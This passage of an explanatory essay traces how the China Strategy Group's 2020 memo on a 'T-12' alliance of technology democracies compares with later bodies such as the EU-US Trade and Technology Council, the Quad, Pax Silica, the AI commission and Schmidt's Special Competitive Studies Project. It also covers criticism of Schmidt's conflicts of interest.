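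Some people who liked the idea had practical doubts. In its commentary *Building A Tech Alliance*, the think tank CSIS observed that alliances are "easy to propose" but "hard to build". An earlier CSIS paper, *Toward a T12*, from October 2021, supports allied cooperation but describes the likely members as economic competitors whose governments naturally favor their own companies. If each of them subsidizes its own chip factories, they may end up with too many. They also regulate differently, since the European Union treats data privacy as a fundamental right, while Americans were still arguing about how much to protect it. Industry leads the setting of technical standards in the United States, while in most countries the government does.

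CNAS kept defending the plan. Its *Unite technodemocracies* (September 2021) welcomed new transatlantic arrangements but pointed out that the technodemocracies still had no forum of their own. In 2022 CNAS researchers warned that autocracies were advancing a "techno-totalitarianism". CNAS was not a neutral judge, given Fontaine's position, but the idea had support elsewhere. The Atlantic Council's *Toward a Democratic Technology Alliance* (2022) was part of a series that also called for a group of ten leading democracies. These defenses do little to answer the objection about rivalry between members, which later events have supported more than the other objections.

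### What governments built instead

No government has created the T-12. A chapter from IE University in Spain describes the Western response as more "bilateral and minilateral cooperation", meaning agreements between two countries or among a few. Four of the arrangements since 2021 overlap with the group's proposal.

| Arrangement | Members | Purpose | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU-US Trade and Technology Council (2021) | The United States and the European Union | Align standards, export controls and investment screening | Dormant. Ministers last met in April 2024. |
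| Quad technology working group (2021) | The United States, Japan, India and Australia | Cooperate on standards, telecommunications and supply chains | Still in existence, with more attention to critical minerals. |
| CHIPS Act international technology fund (2022) | The United States alone, working with partner countries | Support secure telecommunications and chip supply chains abroad | Near its end. The last of five yearly installments is for fiscal year 2027. |
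| Pax Silica (2025) | The United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia at first; Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026 | Secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centers | Active and growing. |

The Trade and Technology Council had the agenda closest to the T-12's. Officials used it to plan for chip shortages and agree on an approach to measuring AI risks, and the contacts they made there helped them coordinate export controls against Russia in 2022. But it had no Asian members, and it dealt with the European Union as a whole, which Cohen and Fontaine had hoped to avoid. It also depended on the goodwill of whoever was in office. After Trump returned in 2025, tariffs dominated the transatlantic agenda and the council stopped meeting.

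The Quad has the opposite gap, since it includes India, Japan and Australia but no Europeans. Its members backed a trial in Palau of open radio networks, which let phone companies combine parts from different makers and so depend less on Huawei. Like the T-12, it has no secretariat, which made it easy to set up and to neglect. India was due to host the leaders' summit in 2025, but it did not take place that year amid a tariff dispute with Washington.

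Washington used neither body for chipmaking equipment, the choke point where it most needed allies. After announcing its own controls in October 2022, it negotiated directly with the Netherlands and Japan, and the three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Cohen and Fontaine had hoped the T-12 would eventually manage this kind of joint export control. The episode suggests that the countries that matter for a given technology may be few enough to coordinate without a formal group. A dozen governments would have brought more political weight, but most of them had no such equipment to withhold.

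The CHIPS Act's fund is the closest existing equivalent to the memo's proposed International Technology Finance Corporation. Both were meant to use public money to help other countries build technology that the US government trusts. But the US State Department runs the fund, whereas the memo proposed an international corporation. Congress also gave the fund only $500 million over five years, less than 0.05% of what China has put into the Belt and Road, although much of the Chinese money went to roads, ports and power stations.

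The standards agency has no real counterpart. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence merged its work with the OECD's in 2024, which put more of the discussion in one place, but neither has the broad task the group described. Weymouth finds in *Digital Disintegration* that states now reshape the digital economy largely outside multilateral institutions, through export controls, infrastructure partnerships and bans on foreign platforms. The group had wanted new institutions to guide that kind of competition, but governments have mostly gone ahead without them.

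Pax Silica comes closest to combining the T-12 with a trust zone. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration on building supply chains among trusted partners. Like the T-12, it is informal and includes several of America's most technologically advanced allies. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, took part in the launch but did not sign the declaration there.

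The larger difference is who counts as trustworthy. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies that bring money, energy and sites for data centers rather than democratic values. Emirati phone companies also built their 5G networks partly with Huawei equipment. Under the rule in The Geneva Observer's example, the Emirates would have been outside the trust zone.

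## What the record shows about influence

No official is known to have said that the memo changed a decision. The closest evidence is David Ignatius's February 2021 Washington Post column, *An Alliance of Techno-Democracies*. After a week of talking to administration officials, he reported that the White House and State Department were quietly discussing such an alliance, and that their plan "could also involve some ideas" from the Schmidt and Cohen paper. He named three: a finance corporation to help countries buy Western products, a standards body, and the trust zones, which might admit only countries that promised to avoid Huawei. The wording is tentative, and the column doesn't make clear whether officials or Ignatius brought up the paper.

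The Geneva Observer reported that Blinken and Sullivan backed the T-12, but Ignatius had written only that they supported the general idea of an alliance. The two articles share several phrases and mention the same Chinese think-tank paper, so they are probably not independent.

### Blinken and the "techno-democracies"

Blinken spoke of a divide between techno-democracies and techno-autocracies at his confirmation hearing on January 19, 2021. The published essay by Cohen and Fontaine could have been his source as easily as the memo, but he had used the word "techno-democracies" before either was public.

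On July 9, 2020, as the group was starting work, Blinken gave a long interview to the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. According to the transcript (Mead 2020, in *Dialogues on American Foreign Policy and World Affairs*), he argued that Trump had alienated the allies America needed against China. He said the United States had about 25% of the world's economic output by itself, but 50 or 60% with its partners. He did not mention techno-democracies in that interview, but on September 22 he made the same argument at a business event and added that "techno-democracies" had to work together much better, including on export controls, investment restrictions and technical standards (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Foreign Policy, Global Trade and National Security*). The essay came out three weeks later.

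Blinken therefore seems to have picked up the word during the summer, while the group was meeting. A member may have suggested it to him, or the group may have taken it from Biden's advisers, since they all moved in the same circles. But Blinken already wanted to rally allies against China in July, too early for the group to have persuaded him of that policy.

The idea of an alliance had other promoters. After the election, Feldstein's *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise* observed that many experts were proposing a "Technology 10". But some of this apparent agreement had a common funder. Schmidt Futures supported the CNAS project that produced the rival alliance plan of October 2020, according to MERICS's *Addressing the China Challenge to Democratic Technology Policy*. A MERICS analyst co-wrote that plan. At its launch, Fontaine said that the idea could take root under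 either "Trump two" or "Biden one", according to CNAS. Schmidt may have helped the alliance idea as much by funding that project as through the memo.

### Where the members went

Two of the eight known members joined the Biden administration.

| Member | Later career |
|---|---|
| Elizabeth Economy | Senior adviser for China at the Commerce Department, 2021 to 2023. Then returned to the Hoover Institution. |
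| Jason Matheny | Senior White House posts on technology and national security from March 2021. Left in 2022 to run the research organization RAND. |
| Jared Cohen | Left Google for the investment bank Goldman Sachs in 2022, as president of global affairs. |
| Richard Fontaine | Remained chief executive of CNAS. |
| Alexandr Wang | Ran Scale AI until June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of it and hired him to lead its work on superintelligence. |

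Of the two jobs, Economy's suggests more influence, because the Commerce Department writes the export controls. She was advising its secretary, Gina Raimondo, when the department restricted chip sales to China in October 2022. But her part in that decision is not public, and the administration hardly needed the memo to find her, since she was already one of the country's best-known China scholars. She is now also a principal at WestExec Advisors, according to the firm's *Elizabeth Economy*. Blinken co-founded the consultancy in 2017.

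Matheny held three titles at once, in the White House, its science office and the National Security Council. He had run the intelligence agencies' research arm and served with Schmidt on the federal AI commission. That record would have made him a candidate for the job even if he had not joined the China Strategy Group.

Members' ties to the administration also predated the group. Axios noted that Kurt Campbell, who co-founded Fontaine's think tank, already had a senior post on Biden's National Security Council. Fontaine could have called Campbell to suggest an idea. The members' careers therefore show that they had access to officials, but not which of their ideas the officials adopted.

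### The federal AI commission

Schmidt's influence is much easier to document at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress created it in 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop AI for its security and defense. Its 15 commissioners included Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business; Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; and Andrew Moore of Google. They began work in March 2019 and issued their final report in March 2021. The commission's mandate did not mention China, but the 750-page final report mentioned it more than 600 times, Northrop found.

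The commission wanted non-defense spending on AI research to double every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026, and the Pentagon to spend another $8 billion a year. Congress came nowhere near the $32 billion. The commission had more success with smaller measures. Its staff drafted legal text that members of Congress could add directly to the annual defense bill, which almost always passes. Northrop counted 54 such pieces of legislation by June 2022. That is a lot for an advisory body, but by the end of 2024 the government had carried out only about a fifth of the commission's recommendations.

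Some of the commission's recommendations resembled the memo's, including a reserve corps of technologists, easier immigration for scientists and closer work among democracies. The commission was more specific about chips. It proposed that the United States stay two generations ahead of China and coordinate with the Netherlands and Japan to keep China from getting advanced chipmaking machines, which is roughly what the three governments agreed to do in 2023. An official who wanted to act on these ideas could use the commission's public report, which came with draft laws, and did not need a private memo that covered similar ground in less detail.

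Sullivan and Blinken, both senior officials, also spoke at the commission's summit that July (Sullivan, 2021, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the National Security Commission*). According to the American Institute of Physics, Blinken told the audience that democracies "have to pass the tech test together". The two men's speeches are good evidence of the commission's standing, but they don't show that it had changed their minds, and Blinken had been making much the same case a year earlier.

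### The Special Competitive Studies Project

The commission closed on October 1, 2021, and four days later Schmidt announced a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). He chairs it and funds it through his family's private foundation, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. Its chief executive, Ylli Bajraktari, had been the commission's executive director, and about a dozen of the commission's staff moved with him. The advisory board has included Robert Work, a former Pentagon official who was the commission's vice chair; Mac Thornberry, the Republican congressman who appointed Schmidt to the commission; Michèle Flournoy, a defense official under Obama; and Nadia Schadlow, who worked on Trump's first national security strategy.

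The name comes from the Special Studies Project, which Henry Kissinger ran for Nelson Rockefeller in the 1950s. Its panels of prominent citizens studied how the United States should compete with the Soviet Union. Their report on defense came out in January 1958, three months after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, and got wide attention because people were already alarmed. Northrop reports that learning about the project inspired Schmidt, who had just published a book on AI with Kissinger.

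SCSP shares Schmidt and a subject with the China Strategy Group, but it took its staff, its mission and much of its leadership from the commission. Apart from Schmidt, none of the group's eight known members became SCSP's chief executive or joined its board of advisers. SCSP would probably exist in much the same form if the group had never met. Northrop's profile could suggest that SCSP grew out of the group's memo, because it moves directly from the memo to SCSP's founding.

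In its first big report, published in September 2022, SCSP urged the United States and its allies to make winning the technology competition with China their main strategic aim, and named 2025 to 2030 as the critical years, according to Roll Call's *High-tech competition with China should be focus, report urges* (2022). Like the memo, the report treated technology as the center of the rivalry and called for allies to be involved. SCSP also proposed a military strategy, "Offset-X", and wanted Congress to use it as the framework for the next defense bill. Press accounts of the memo describe nothing comparable. The 2020 group had also warned against provoking cycles of retaliation, a caution that is less evident in SCSP's report, with its focus on winning by a deadline.

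The Special Competitive Studies Project's *The Future of the International Techno-Economic Order* (2025) is closer to the memo. In January 2025, as Trump prepared to take office, it advised his team to promote American-led platforms over Chinese ones and to "rally allies" to deny rivals strategic technologies. Platforms, allies and choke points had all been in the 2020 memo, and SCSP was now offering that program to the other party.

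By 2026 SCSP had about 50 employees in Arlington, Virginia, and organized events as much as it wrote reports. It holds a large annual AI exhibition in Washington and conferences on robotics and biotechnology, and has pushed for fusion energy. Its grants to other organizations include one to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute for its Critical Technology Tracker, the source of the much-quoted figure that China leads research in 66 of 74 technologies. The tracker counts highly cited scientific papers, and a grant from Schmidt cannot change those counts. But his foundation helped pay for the tracker, which is relevant to readers who see the figure as independent support for his warnings.

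### From rivalry to deterrence

In March 2025 Schmidt and Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It mainly argues that a country about to gain sole control of such a system would threaten every rival's survival, so rivals would try to stop it first. They could steal from its laboratories, corrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb its data centers. Since each government knows that the others can do this, none has much to gain from racing for dominance. The paper calls this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

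The rest of the strategy continues the memo's concern with choke points and secure supply chains. It calls for governments to track advanced chips as closely as they track uranium, and to keep the chips and the most capable models away from terrorists and hostile states. It also calls for more chip factories in the United States, because a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply. Both documents express the hope of competing with China without a war.

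In 2020 the group feared that China would take the lead. Five years later Schmidt and Wang also feared what would happen if the United States tried to build an unbeatable lead, and they argued against a government crash program modeled on the Manhattan Project. The complaint about unequal rules mattered less, since their plan depends on both countries being equally able to sabotage each other. They also saw China as a possible partner, because it has as much reason as America to keep AI-designed weapons from terrorists. But the 2025 paper was not a revised statement by the China Strategy Group, since Hendrycks had not been a member and the group's other known members did not sign it.

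An obvious weakness of the plan is that a government might attack too early or too late, because it can't see how close a rival's laboratory is to superintelligence as easily as it can count missiles. Researchers at RAND, which Matheny was by then running, soon published their own doubts that threats of sabotage would keep the peace.

Although Schmidt also talks about deterrence, the spread of Chinese platforms is the memo theme he has been most consistent about. In August 2025 he and Selina Xu argued in the New York Times that Silicon Valley was too fixated on superhuman AI while China was using existing AI throughout its economy. At Davos in January 2026 he warned that Europe would come to depend on Chinese models unless it invested in its own open models. He had made a similar point to Northrop in 2022, when he asked readers to imagine that most platforms were "defined and built first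 in China".

### Criticism of Schmidt's role

Schmidt has advised the government on technology while investing in companies that sell it. When Northrop profiled him in June 2022, he was chairman of SandboxAQ, an AI company spun off from Google's parent, and sat on the board of Rebellion Defense, an AI contractor. Rebellion had won a $1.5 million Air Force contract in 2021, and two of its employees had worked on Biden's transition. Schmidt had also helped fund America's Frontier Fund, a nonprofit investor led by Gilman Louie, who served with him on the AI commission. He was open about his position at Google. At a commission conference in 2019, he introduced a Pentagon general and a Google executive by saying that he worked "with, and for, both of them", and joked that he was disclosing his conflict of interest.

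An SCSP spokesperson told Northrop that the commissioners generally avoided discussing particular companies, and withdrew from discussions in which they thought they had a conflict of interest. Northrop found no evidence that the government had given special treatment to any company in which Schmidt had invested, or that Google had won contracts because of him. This finding is important but narrow. Schmidt could benefit from the commission's advice without special treatment, because most AI companies gain if Congress spends billions more on AI. The finding also dates from 2022, before he founded a military drone company and, in March 2025, became chief executive of the rocket maker Relativity Space.

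The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued the AI commission in September 2019 for access to its meetings and records. A federal court ruled that December that the commission had to release documents on request, and in June 2020 that it also had to open its meetings. EPIC obtained hundreds of pages of documents. John Davisson, its litigation director, said that industry had been "steering the ship" and that so much of federal AI policy should not be in the hands of one person with "a vested interest". The SCSP spokesperson replied that officials seek out people like Schmidt for their expertise and make the decisions themselves. That is a fair answer on who holds power, but it doesn't explain why the commission had resisted opening its meetings.

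In March 2022 Politico reported that more than a dozen employees of the White House science office had past connections to Schmidt, and that Schmidt Futures was indirectly paying two of them. Schmidt Futures denied any impropriety and said that 20 organizations had pooled money to help a "chronically underfunded" office. If Congress gives the office too little to hire experts, it needs outside money to have them. But staff whose salaries come partly from a technology investor may find it harder to give advice that would cost the industry money.

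Critics also thought the China threat was convenient for Google, Schmidt's old company. In a 2022 interview with Axios he called antitrust "a domestic issue" and said the real issue was to compete against China and win. He declined to discuss this with Northrop. Gary Rieschel, a member of the China Strategy Group, told her that Schmidt was "100 percent sincere" and wanted no personal advancement. Rieschel may well be right, but owning billions of dollars of stock in a large technology company can still lead a sincere man to overestimate how much the country needs such companies. The argument did not protect Google, which the Justice Department sued in October 2020, while the group was at work. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

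Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment gave the best general defense. He said the government could not "hermetically seal" itself off from private interests and should follow the ethics rules carefully without driving away people like Schmidt. Schmidt had written the foreword to Bateman's report on decoupling, but the government does need people who understand the technology, and most of them have worked for companies that make it.

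Almost none of this criticism concerns the China Strategy Group. EPIC sued the commission, Politico wrote about the science office, and the complaints about investments apply to everything Schmidt did in Washington. The group had no official powers and no contracts to influence. It was also not subject to the disclosure rules that the court had applied to the commission a month before the group started work. Nobody has shown that Schmidt and Cohen chose a private group for that reason, and private groups often write memos for incoming administrations. But this group sent officials advice on an industry in which several members had a stake, and about half of its members are still unknown.
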